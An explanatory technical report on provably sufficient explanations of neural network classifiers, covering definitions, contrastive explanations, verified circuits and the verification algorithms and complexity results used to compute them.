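# Provable explanations of neural network classifiers and how abstraction and refinement make them cheaper to compute

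## What a provable explanation of a classifier's decision is

A provable explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features with a mathematical guarantee that, while those features keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the decision. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, e.g. a photograph of a road sign to "stop" or "yield". This report covers neural network classifiers, whose decisions result from thousands or millions of numerical weights that people can't simply read as reasons. Research on provable explanations is called formal explainable AI, or formal XAI. It is well suited to safety-critical applications, where somebody may have to certify the explanation itself.

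A provable explanation guarantees that certain features are enough to determine the classifier's decision, but not that the decision is correct. For example, if a network mistakes a 3 for an 8, its decision still has a provable explanation.

### Features, scores and the margin

A neural network classifier takes in a list of numbers, the input features. In a greyscale image each pixel is a feature; in a loan application the features might be income, age and existing debt. The network turns these numbers into one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. (Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but that step never changes which class comes first.)

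The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If t is the class that the network predicts for the original input, then for any input z

margin(z) = score of t at z − highest score of any other class at z

and the prediction holds at z while this number is positive. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, put the property to be proved in this form.

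A network small enough to work through by hand makes this concrete. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1. They feed three hidden neurons, the intermediate units of the network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero:

- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 + x3)

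There are two classes, A and B, with the scores

- A = h1 + h3
- B = h2 + 0.5

For the input (1,1,1), the hidden neurons take the values 3, 3 and 2. This gives A = 5 and B = 3.5, so the network predicts class A with a margin of 1.5.

No input is ever negative and neither is any weight, so the sums inside the three neurons never fall below zero and ReLU changes nothing. That allows us to write the scores directly in terms of the inputs: A = 2x1 + 2x2 + x3, and B = 2x1 + x3 + 0.5. Subtracting,

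margin = A − B = 2x2 − 0.5

for every input in the range. x1 and x3 matter a good deal to each score, but they raise both scores by the same amount and cancel. The network predicts A exactly when x2 is above 0.25.

### Sufficient, minimal and minimum explanations

To fix a feature is to hold it at its value in the input; to free it is to let it vary within the permitted range. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if fixing them guarantees the predicted class whatever the free features do. For an input x and a set of features S:

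S is sufficient ⇔ margin(z) > 0 for every permitted z that agrees with x on all the features in S

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this definition. It permits only inputs within a chosen distance ε (the perturbation radius) of the original. In the small network, we can let each free input range over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

For the earlier input (1,1,1), fixing x2 at 1 gives a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for any values of x1 and x3, so {x2} is sufficient. If we instead fix x1 and x3 at 1 and let x2 vary, the prediction can change. At x2 = 0 the scores are A = 3 and B = 3.5, and the network predicts B. So {x1, x3} is not sufficient, although it contains two of the three features.

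A sufficient set of features is easy to find, because fixing every feature leaves nothing that could change the prediction. Researchers therefore look for small sets, on the view that a smaller explanation is more informative. Two standards of smallness are easily confused. A minimal explanation is a sufficient set from which no single feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency, while a minimum explanation is a sufficient set with the fewest possible features.

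If a sufficient set is minimal, meaning that dropping any single feature makes it insufficient, then dropping several features also makes it insufficient. This is because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, as fixing more features can only shrink the range of inputs the guarantee has to cover. If a subset missing several features were sufficient, we could add features back until only one was missing, and the result would still be sufficient, which contradicts the definition of minimal.

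In the small network, every sufficient set must contain x2, and {x2} is enough, so it is the only minimal explanation and also the minimum one. The two standards can differ for a college admissions classifier from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020). The classifier admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one further condition: they have applied before, have a high grade average, or have work experience. Suppose a first-time applicant failed the exam and has neither good grades nor work experience. The failed exam alone guarantees rejection. The other three facts together also guarantee it, and none of them can be dropped. Both sets are therefore minimal, but only the failed exam is minimum, because it is a single feature.

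Darwiche and Hirth point out that a decision can have a very large number of minimal explanations. A minimal explanation may therefore be only one of many answers to what guaranteed the decision, and an applicant who received only the three-feature explanation might reasonably feel misled about the exam.

### How this differs from importance scores and sampled rules

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017) score each feature's importance to one prediction, but the scores don't show which features are enough to guarantee that prediction. Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Anchors*, 2018) returns a set of conditions, but it uses random samples to establish that the prediction holds under them with high probability, so exceptions can remain.

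The small network shows both gaps. For a linear function with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the averages are 0.5, and the SHAP values for the margin at (1,1,1) are 1 for x2 and 0 for the other two, which picks out the right feature. But if we add 1 to the score of class A, the margin becomes 2x2 + 0.5. This is positive for every input, so no feature needs to be fixed to guarantee the prediction, yet the SHAP value of x2 is still 1.

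If we fix x1 and x3 and sample x2 uniformly, the network predicts A in 75% of draws, less than the 95% that Ribeiro and colleagues require of an anchor. If the sampling distribution instead put x2 below 0.25 only one time in fifty, the same two conditions would pass, even though the network would still assign the input (1,0,1) to class B. The problem also arises in practice. In image tests by Bassan and colleagues, at most a quarter of the sets that Anchors returned were sufficient.

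### Where the idea came from

In logic, a prime implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, none of which can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied this idea to classifiers that compute the probability of a class from features such as medical test results. A prime-implicant explanation of a decision is a set of features, none of which can be dropped, whose values guarantee the decision however the other features change. Their method first translates the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input. Explanations are then comparatively easy to extract, but the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

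Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided the translation. They wrote the classifier as a set of constraints and, for one input at a time, used a general-purpose solver to check whether a given set of feature values logically entails the prediction. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it; here the observation is the prediction and the hypotheses are the feature values. This made it possible to explain neural networks, though only very small ones, with a single hidden layer and at most 20 hidden neurons. The method works with any suitable solver, so it improves as solvers do. Ignatiev and colleagues also suggested scaling it up with abstraction refinement, which replaces a complicated system with a simpler one and restores detail only where the simpler one is too crude.

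Darwiche and Hirth then introduced the term "sufficient reason", along with a wider theory of why a decision holds. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats prime-implicant explanations, sufficient reasons and abductive explanations as the same thing. But a sufficient reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense is minimal by definition, whereas a "sufficient explanation", as Bassan and colleagues use the term, need not be. Boumazouza and colleagues call a set that is sufficient but perhaps not minimal a "weak" abductive explanation.

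### Proving the claim

Trying out many inputs can refute a claim of sufficiency but can't establish it, because the free features can take infinitely many combinations of values. To establish it, one uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a given set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest in a series of contests in which verifiers compete on speed and scalability.

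The basic vocabulary is short.

- A counterexample is a permitted input that changes the predicted class, as (1,0,1) does when x1 and x3 are fixed in the small network.
- A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim.
- It is complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

Usage varies somewhat between papers, but this is close to the definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). A verifier that is sound but incomplete may instead return "unknown", which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists as a third answer.

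A sound verifier keeps an explanation sufficient, because any feature it certifies as safe to free can be freed without changing the classifier's decision. Completeness matters for minimality. When an incomplete verifier can't determine whether a feature can be freed, the safe course is to keep that feature fixed, so the explanation may include unnecessary features.

### Why it is expensive

Each check is hard because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU neurons. Running the network once is enough to confirm a proposed counterexample, but no known method can always find one, or rule them all out, in time polynomial in the size of the network. The difficulty comes roughly from the number of patterns the neurons can form. Each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons do which, the network is a linear function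 and the question is easy. But 20 neurons allow up to about a million such patterns, and 100 neurons allow up to about 10^30. One line of algebra was enough for the small network above because only one pattern mattered.

In practice, verifiers avoid most of this enumeration. According to Bassan's 2025 lecture slides, *Formal XAI*, they could handle networks of under 100 neurons in 2017 and around 10 million in 2023–2025, though state-of-the-art models are still out of range. Some checks on some large networks are therefore feasible, but far from all checks are quick.

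Computing a minimal explanation takes many checks. The standard procedure starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, with one check per feature. An image from MNIST, a widely used test collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and so needs 784 checks. Ignatiev and colleagues needed about 53 seconds on average to explain one such image, for networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons. That is less than a tenth of a second per check, so at this size the process was slow because of the number of checks. On larger networks, the individual checks become slow too. A minimum explanation is even harder to compute, since the number of checks can grow exponentially in the worst case, and Ignatiev and colleagues found none for the digit images within an hour.

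Each feature the procedure frees enlarges the set of inputs that the next check has to cover, so the checks tend to get harder as the explanation gets smaller.

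## Choosing the features, the permitted changes and the form of the claim

Before any computation starts, someone has to decide what counts as a feature, which changes to permit, and what the verifier should prove. The same network and image can have an empty explanation under one set of choices and an explanation of several hundred pixels under another.

### What counts as a feature

People often want an explanation in larger units than the network's individual inputs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three numbers (red, green and blue). Bassan and colleagues fix or free all three channels of a pixel together, which leaves 1,024 features. This cuts the number of checks to a third and makes it possible to draw the explanation on the image. The explanation is less precise, though, because it includes a whole pixel even if only the red channel matters.

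In tabular data, each column is a natural feature. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old loan applicant with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. If the network approves the loan, one possible explanation is {employed, good loan history}, which leaves income and age free to vary.

Text is more awkward, because a word can't be made slightly larger or smaller. In a test on medical sentences, Bassan and colleagues instead changed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence, reasoning that small changes to it preserve the sentence's meaning. The explanations contained 6.67 features on average, but each feature is a number in the embedding rather than a word, so a reader can't easily tell what the explanation fixes. Some researchers use human-readable concepts instead.

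### Components inside the network

The features can also be parts of the network itself. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand. Much of this work looks for circuits, small parts of a network (e.g. a dozen neurons) that produce a given behaviour by themselves. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it with a constant, such as zero or an average (called patching), and compare the outputs.

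The usual tests cover a finite sample of inputs, so exceptions can remain, as they can with Anchors. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier instead. For a circuit C, a continuous set of inputs Z and a tolerance δ, they require that

‖scores of C at z − scores of the whole network at z‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

The circuit has to reproduce the scores approximately, whereas a sufficient set only has to preserve the predicted class. Verifiers normally handle one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

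The search removes one component at a time for as long as the circuit still passes a test, which uses either sampled inputs or the verifier. On MNIST, the sampled version took 0.31 seconds and found circuits of 12.6 neurons on average, but only about 19% of these stayed within the tolerance over the whole input region. The verified version took about ten minutes and found circuits of 15.8 neurons on average, all of which stayed within it. The guarantee therefore required about three more neurons per circuit and roughly two thousand times as much computation.

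The patching constant is also a choice, and a neuron may never take the value zero. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits against every combination of values that the neurons outside the circuit can reach over a region of inputs. Of the MNIST circuits found with zero patching, 58% met this standard.

Adding a component to a working circuit can break it, whereas a sufficient set of input features stays sufficient when more features are added. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network that combines six components by exclusive or, so that equal components cancel in pairs. The whole network outputs x2. Component 1 computes x2, so it alone is a working circuit, while components 2 and 3 both compute x1. Adding component 2 to component 1 breaks the circuit, and adding component 3 as well repairs it. Removing any single component from the circuit {1, 2, 3} therefore breaks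 it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not.

The convenient property holds again, under certain conditions, when a circuit is certified against input changes and patching values at the same time. One condition is that any mixture of reachable activations must itself be reachable. This seems to me a demanding assumption to make about networks in general, because their neurons tend to vary together.

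### The whole domain or a small neighbourhood

In their 2018 work on abductive explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues let each free feature take any value in its range. Queiroz and colleagues do the same. This gives the strongest guarantee but requires the most computation, which *Slice and Explain* aims to reduce by dividing the input domain into pieces. If a free feature ranges from l to u with midpoint m, a set of fixed features is sufficient over the whole range exactly when it is sufficient over both [l, m] and [m, u]. A counterexample in either half therefore shows that the set is not sufficient over the whole range.

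The two halves of an input range can be easier to check than the whole range. The solver uses a yes/no variable for each ReLU neuron to record whether the neuron passes its sum on or outputs zero, and these variables cause much of the difficulty. For example, a neuron might compute the sum −x1 + 2x2, where x1 lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so the neuron could be in either state. If x2 stays in the upper half of its range, from 0.35 to 0.5, the sum can't fall below zero and the solver no longer needs the variable for that neuron.

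Slicing three features produces up to eight pieces, which also adds overhead. Queiroz and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets, using networks with 16 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, slicing never saved time. With four hidden layers and three sliced features, the total time fell by 40% on a heart-disease dataset, from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds, but rose by 35% on a hepatitis dataset. Slicing tended to help where it removed many yes/no variables. They picked the features to slice at random, so a better choice might give better results. Even the four-layer networks have only 64 hidden neurons, so these times suggest how much computation whole-domain guarantees require.

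The alternative is to permit only changes up to a perturbation radius ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 lets each free pixel move by about 2.5 of the usual 255 grey levels, which a viewer would hardly notice. Bassan and colleagues measured the effect of the radius on MNIST images:

| Radius ε | Mean explanation size (pixels) | Share of the image | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
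| 0.007 | 59.4 | 7.6% | 53 |
| 0.008 | 87.5 | 11.2% | 63 |
| 0.009 | 119.0 | 15.2% | 82 |
| 0.010 | 153.2 | 19.5% | 95 |
| 0.011 | 187.0 | 23.8% | 102 |
| 0.012 | 219.5 | 28.0% | 110 |

The largest radius is 1.7 times the smallest, but its explanations are 3.7 times as large and take about twice as long to compute. At ε = 0.007, the standard deviation of explanation size across images is 95.6 pixels, which is more than the mean, so a minority of images with large explanations probably raises the average.

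To see why the size is so sensitive, suppose that a classifier labels a 784-pixel image with a margin of 10, and that each free pixel can lower the margin by up to ε, independently of the others. Then k pixels can be free at once as long as kε < 10.

- At ε = 0.01, all 784 pixels can be free, because together they lower the margin by at most 7.84. The explanation is empty.
- At ε = 0.02, at most 499 pixels can be free, so the explanation has 285.
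- At ε = 0.1, at most 99 can be free, so the explanation has 685, which is most of the image.

Real networks aren't this simple, but both extremes occur for the same reason. An explanation is empty whenever the network is robust at the chosen radius, meaning that no permitted change to any combination of features alters the class. In the small network from earlier, the input (1,1,1) has a margin of at least 1.5 − 2ε when every feature can move by ε. The empty set is therefore sufficient for any radius below 0.75, and the explanation becomes {x2} only from 0.75 onwards. An empty explanation confirms robustness but, like one that contains nearly the whole image, it doesn't help identify which features the decision depends on.

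A useful radius lies in between, and the mathematics doesn't determine where. Bassan and colleagues used 0.01 for MNIST and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, because verification benchmarks commonly use it. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they used 0.001 because the network wasn't very robust. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but they aren't based on the changes the network's inputs would undergo in use. Because the radii differ, one also can't compare explanation sizes across the datasets as if the guarantees were equally strong.

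### Contrastive explanations

A sufficient explanation shows why the network made a prediction. Someone whose loan application failed may be more interested in what would have to change. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing their values, while keeping all others fixed, can change the prediction. In the small network, {x2} is the only contrastive explanation for the input (1,1,1), since the prediction depends on x2 alone.

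Here the contrastive explanation and the minimal sufficient explanation are the same set. In general they differ, but each kind determines the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each set.

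If a set S shares no feature with some contrastive set C, then fixing S leaves all of C free to change, and some change to C alters the class, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, then some change to the features outside S alters the class, so those features include a contrastive set that shares no feature with S.

The college admissions classifier shows the relationship better than the small network does. The rejected applicant from that example could gain admission by changing the exam result together with any one of the other three facts, so there are three contrastive sets:

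- {exam, previous application}
- {exam, grades}
- {exam, work experience}

One can hit all three with {exam} alone, or with {previous application, grades, work experience}. These are the two minimal sufficient explanations from before.

Because of this duality, if a contrastive set has only one feature, every sufficient explanation must contain that feature. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a feature in no contrastive set is also in no minimal sufficient explanation. A smallest hitting set of all the contrastive sets is a minimum explanation. Finding such a set is NP-hard, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often more efficient than searching for a minimum explanation directly. Hadad and colleagues use a similar duality for circuits to obtain a lower bound on circuit size.

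Contrastive explanations can also expose a classifier's shortcuts. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model made of decision trees to distinguish real MNIST digits from computer-generated ones. For one real image of a 6, they found many pixels near the edge that could each change the prediction on their own. The generated images often had a few grey pixels at the edge, which real ones rarely have, and the model had learned to rely on this defect.

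### Guarantees against one rival class

Ordinary sufficiency treats all changes of class alike, although some mistakes are worse than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a stop sign. The network would most easily confuse it with "no passing", but confusing it with "60 kph" would be far more dangerous. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user name the rival class.

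ViTaX first ranks the features by how strongly they affect a change from the predicted class to the rival. It then uses binary search to find the largest k for which the top k features can all vary by ε, with the rest of the input fixed, while the predicted class provably keeps a higher score than the rival. The number of checks therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of features. In an example with 16 features, the property fails for the top 16 and the top 8 but holds for the top 4, and the search ends at the top 5.

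This guarantee is easy to misread because the listed features are allowed to vary, whereas in a sufficient explanation they stay fixed. Letting more features vary therefore makes the guarantee stronger, at least for a given ranking. The guarantee doesn't rule out a third class overtaking the predicted one. It is useful for someone who knows which error to worry about, but it doesn't establish that the listed features are enough to determine the decision.

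The hitting-set duality doesn't hold for targeted questions either. Ignatiev and colleagues note that it covers contrastive explanations that allow a change to any other class, but not those that require a change to one chosen class.

### Regions instead of fixed values

An explanation that fixes a patient's cholesterol at exactly 233 doesn't apply to a patient at 234. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) addresses this by letting each feature in the explanation take any value in a set. In the small network, one can widen the condition x2 = 1 to x2 > 0.25. The hitting-set duality still holds for these explanations.

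However, separate ranges can't express a relationship between features. If a network predicts a class whenever x2 is greater than x1, no pair of separate ranges describes that region exactly. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows an explanation to be any logical formula that guarantees the class. In one of its examples, a network predicts the risk of a heart attack, and the boundary between high and low risk depends on age and cholesterol together.

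Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, produces the formulas. It starts from two statements that can't both be true. Here, P is that the input has exactly the given values, and Q is that the network assigns the input to some other class. An interpolant is a formula that follows from P, contradicts Q, and uses only the variables that P and Q share, here the input features. For the small network at (1,1,1), "x2 > 0.25" is an interpolant because it follows from x2 = 1 and rules out every class other than A.

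On the heart-attack model, which has 13 features and 50 hidden neurons, an ordinary minimal explanation took 13 solver calls and left 38% of the features free. Interpolation took one call and half the time, and no feature had to keep its exact value. But its formulas contained 51 inequalities on average, which makes them hard for a person to use as an explanation. Labbaf and colleagues could simplify one type of formula to about four inequalities, but this raised the average time from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds, and the same exhaustive simplification timed out on their larger models.

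### Inputs that never occur

All of these guarantees are open to the objection that the free features can take combinations of values that never occur. If "pregnant" and "sex" are separate features, a verifier may check inputs that describe pregnant men. If it finds a counterexample among them, it will keep a feature in the explanation because of a case that can't arise. For images, a small radius reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since cameras don't usually alter each pixel in the way that would most change a network's output. The objection is weaker where somebody might tamper with the input, because an attacker can use atypical data.

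One response is to exclude impossible inputs. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on inputs that violate a known constraint. In practice, they assign the predicted class to every impossible input, so that none can be a counterexample, and then apply existing methods. They prove that each explanation computed without the constraint either remains minimal once the constraint is applied or contains a shorter explanation.

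One example is a classifier that decides which students to interview. It selects a student who took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic or Knowledge Representation. Without constraints, the only minimal explanation is that the student took Probability and Artificial Intelligence and didn't take Logic. But the university requires Probability for anyone who takes Artificial Intelligence, so the explanation can leave Probability out.

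Constraints can also produce explanations containing features that don't affect the decision. If x1 never exceeds x2 in the small network, fixing x1 at 1 forces x2 to be 1 as well, so {x1} becomes a minimal sufficient explanation. Yet x1 cancels out of the margin and has no influence on the decision. The explanation is correct given the constraint, but it reflects a regularity in the data as much as the workings of the network. Someone who wants to know which features affect the network's decision may prefer an explanation computed without the constraint.

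Constraints of this kind also have to be known in advance. Course prerequisites can be written down, but nobody has a formula for what a photograph of a road sign looks like. A second network could classify inputs as realistic or unrealistic, but the verifier would then have to analyze both networks, and any errors in the second would weaken the guarantee. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) examines the computational hardness of explaining models within the data distribution. Bassan and colleagues cite it among the works on why provable explanations take so much computation.

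## Checking that a set of features is sufficient

To check a set of features, one gives a verifier the network and a box of permitted inputs, and the verifier looks for a counterexample in the box. If a feature has the value v in the original input, its side of the box is

- the single point [v, v] if the feature is fixed
- the interval [v − ε, v + ε], or the feature's whole range, if it is free

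The verifier searches for an input z in the box with margin(z) ≤ 0. The set is sufficient exactly when no such input exists. With ten classes, this means showing that none of the other nine classes scores as high as the predicted class on any input in the box.

If every feature is free, the query is the standard test of local robustness, the property that verification researchers study most. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines the general query as a robustness test in which only a chosen subset of features may vary. Existing verifiers can therefore answer this query without modification.

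A verifier can give three answers, which De Palma and colleagues encode as 1, −1 and 0:

- Proved (1): the margin is positive everywhere in the box.
- Refuted (−1): the verifier has found a counterexample.
- Undecided (0): the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time.

### Searching for a counterexample

Many verifiers first try to refute the claim, because this takes little computation. A common method is projected gradient descent. It starts from an input in the box, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and moves the input back into the box whenever a step leaves it. In the small network with x1 and x3 fixed at 1, the margin is 2x2 − 0.5, so each step lowers x2. Once x2 falls to 0.25, the margin is zero and the search has found a counterexample.

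A failed search does not prove that the set is sufficient, because the method can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the margin. A proof has to cover the whole box, usually by computing a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in it. If the bound is positive, the set is sufficient. If it is negative, the set may still be sufficient, because the true minimum can be higher than the bound.

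### Interval propagation

The simplest way to get a lower bound is to compute a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The highest possible value is computed the opposite way. ReLU then turns any negative end of the range into zero.

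Take the small network with x2 fixed at 1, and let x1 and x3 range from 0 to 1. Then

- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + 1) lies in [1, 3]
- h2 = ReLU(2x1 + x3) lies in [0, 3]
- h3 = ReLU(1 + x3) lies in [1, 2]

so A = h1 + h3 lies in [2, 5], and B = h2 + 0.5 lies in [0.5, 3.5]. The two ranges overlap. As far as these numbers go, the margin could be as low as 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, and the check is undecided, even though the true margin is 1.5 throughout the box.

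A equals 2 only when x1 and x3 are both 0, and B equals 3.5 only when they are both 1, so no input produces both values. Interval propagation keeps a separate range for each neuron and no information about how neurons vary together. It must therefore include the case where h1 is at its lowest and h2 is at its highest, even though both rise with x1.

Intervals are enough to prove sufficiency when the class scores are far apart. Bassan and colleagues illustrate sufficiency with a toy network in which fixing two of the three inputs keeps the predicted class's score between 46 and 55 and the other class's score between 15 and 22. Computing the intervals takes only roughly as much computation as running the network twice. But the ranges tend to widen with every layer, and on a deep network they are often too wide to prove anything.

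### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep track of the shared inputs. CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, starts from the margin and works backwards, substituting for each neuron a linear function of the layer before it until only the input features remain. For the small network this gives

margin = h1 + h3 − h2 − 0.5
= (2x1 + x2) + (x2 + x3) − (2x1 + x3) − 0.5
= 2x2 − 0.5

Here x1 and x3 cancel before the verifier substitutes any ranges. With x2 fixed at 1, the bound is 1.5, and the verifier certifies that {x2} is sufficient.

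The substitution is exact in this case because every neuron passes on its sum unchanged throughout the box. In general, a neuron's sum s might range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Such a neuron is called unstable, and no single linear function matches its output. CROWN instead uses one line below the output and one above it:

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

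The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, from (l, 0) to (u, u). CROWN replaces each neuron that raises the margin with its lower line, and each neuron that reduces the margin with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true margin. Its minimum over the box is easy to find because each free feature contributes separately and can be set to whichever end of its interval makes the function smaller. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

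Some verifiers use zonotopes to preserve the same kind of information while working forwards through the network. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. If x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x3 = 0.5 + 0.5e3, then h1 = 2 + e1, h2 = 1.5 + e1 + 0.5e3 and h3 = 1.5 + 0.5e3. The unknowns cancel in the margin, which is again 1.5.

Linear bounds lose precision at unstable neurons. A slightly different network shows how. Subtract 2 inside the first two neurons and raise the constant in B from 0.5 to 1.75:

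- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2)
- h2 = ReLU(2x1 + x3 − 2)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 + x3)
- A = h1 + h3 and B = h2 + 1.75

Fix x2 and x3 at 1, and free x1. Now h1 and h2 are both equal to ReLU(s) with s = 2x1 − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. They cancel, h3 is 2, and the margin is 0.25 for every value of x1. The set {x2, x3} is therefore sufficient. But CROWN has to use the lower line for h1 and the upper line for h2, which gives

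margin ≥ αs − (s + 1)/2 + 0.25 = (α − 0.5)s − 0.25

At s = 0 the right-hand side is −0.25 for every α, so no choice of slope can prove the claim. This happens because the bound allows one of two identical neurons to be low while the other is high.

### Exact solving

An exact solver works out what the unstable neurons do instead of approximating their outputs. Once we know which neurons pass on their sums, the network is linear, and linear programming can, in polynomial time, either find a violating input or show that none exists. In the modified network, h1 and h2 either both pass on their sums or both output zero, and the margin is 0.25 in each case.

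Trying every pattern would take far too long on a larger network. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays the decisions as long as possible. It treats each neuron's sum and output as two separate variables and first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints alone. It then repairs the neurons whose output doesn't match their sum, one at a time. If a neuron keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the problem into the two cases for that neuron and solves each separately. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Another exact method is mixed-integer programming, which uses yes/no variables like those in *Slice and Explain*.

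According to Boumazouza and colleagues, earlier methods for computing provable explanations rely heavily on exact solvers such as Marabou, which run only on ordinary processors and don't scale to large networks.

### Branch and bound

Today's leading verifiers combine cheap bounds with case splits. De Palma and colleagues set out the procedure, called branch and bound, roughly as follows:

1. Put the original query on a list of unresolved problems.
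2. Search for a counterexample. If there is one, stop with the answer "refuted".
3. Take a problem off the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, this problem is finished.
4. Otherwise, split the problem into two easier ones and add both to the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty, which means that the claim is proved.

The usual split is on the sign of the sum entering one unstable ReLU, which makes that neuron exactly linear in each half. In the modified network, we can split on the sum of h1, which is 2x1 − 1. If it is at least zero, then x1 is at least 0.5 and the sum of h2 can't be negative either. Both neurons then equal s, and the bound rises from −0.25 to the true value of 0.25. If the sum of h1 is at most zero, both neurons output zero and the bound is again 0.25, so the split settles a query that linear bounds alone could not.

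This requires the verifier to carry the new constraint on x1 over to h2. Otherwise, it would have to split on h2 as well. The β-CROWN technique builds such constraints into the linear bounds, so each split can tighten the result without calling a slower solver.

A verifier can also split the range of an input feature. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does this for small networks and splits on neurons for larger ReLU networks. De Palma and colleagues prefer to split on neurons when there are many input features. Halving the range of one pixel out of 784 changes the query very little, but fixing the behaviour of an influential neuron can change it a lot.

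In the worst case the verifier has to check every pattern, but it can usually use the bounds to resolve most branches long before it has split on every neuron. The subproblems are also independent, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of them at once.

### How hard one check can be

Katz and colleagues offered a proof in 2017 that finding a violating input is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

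One half of the proof has to show that the problem is in NP, i.e. that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of active and inactive neurons as the certificate, which takes one bit per ReLU. The counterexample itself might be too long, because its features are real numbers and Katz and colleagues gave no limit on how many digits they might need. Given the pattern, linear programming can check quickly whether a matching counterexample exists. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below some fixed limit, however many inputs there are.

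The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "P or Q or not R", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Small groups of neurons can imitate "not", "or" and "and", so that the network's output equals the number of satisfied clauses when every input is 0 or 1. The difficulty is that a network also accepts fractions. The component that Katz and colleagues had designed to exclude them let some through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

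z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so z is zero only if x is 0 or 1. Requiring z = 0 for each input forces the network to solve the puzzle.

The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem remains in NP for any piecewise linear activation function.

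Certifying that a set of features is sufficient means showing that no violating input exists, which makes the problem coNP-complete. Papers on explanations often call it NP-complete, as Bassan and colleagues do. The distinction matters because a counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method gives every true claim of sufficiency a short proof. Someone who receives such a claim therefore usually has to trust the verifier, including its handling of rounding errors.

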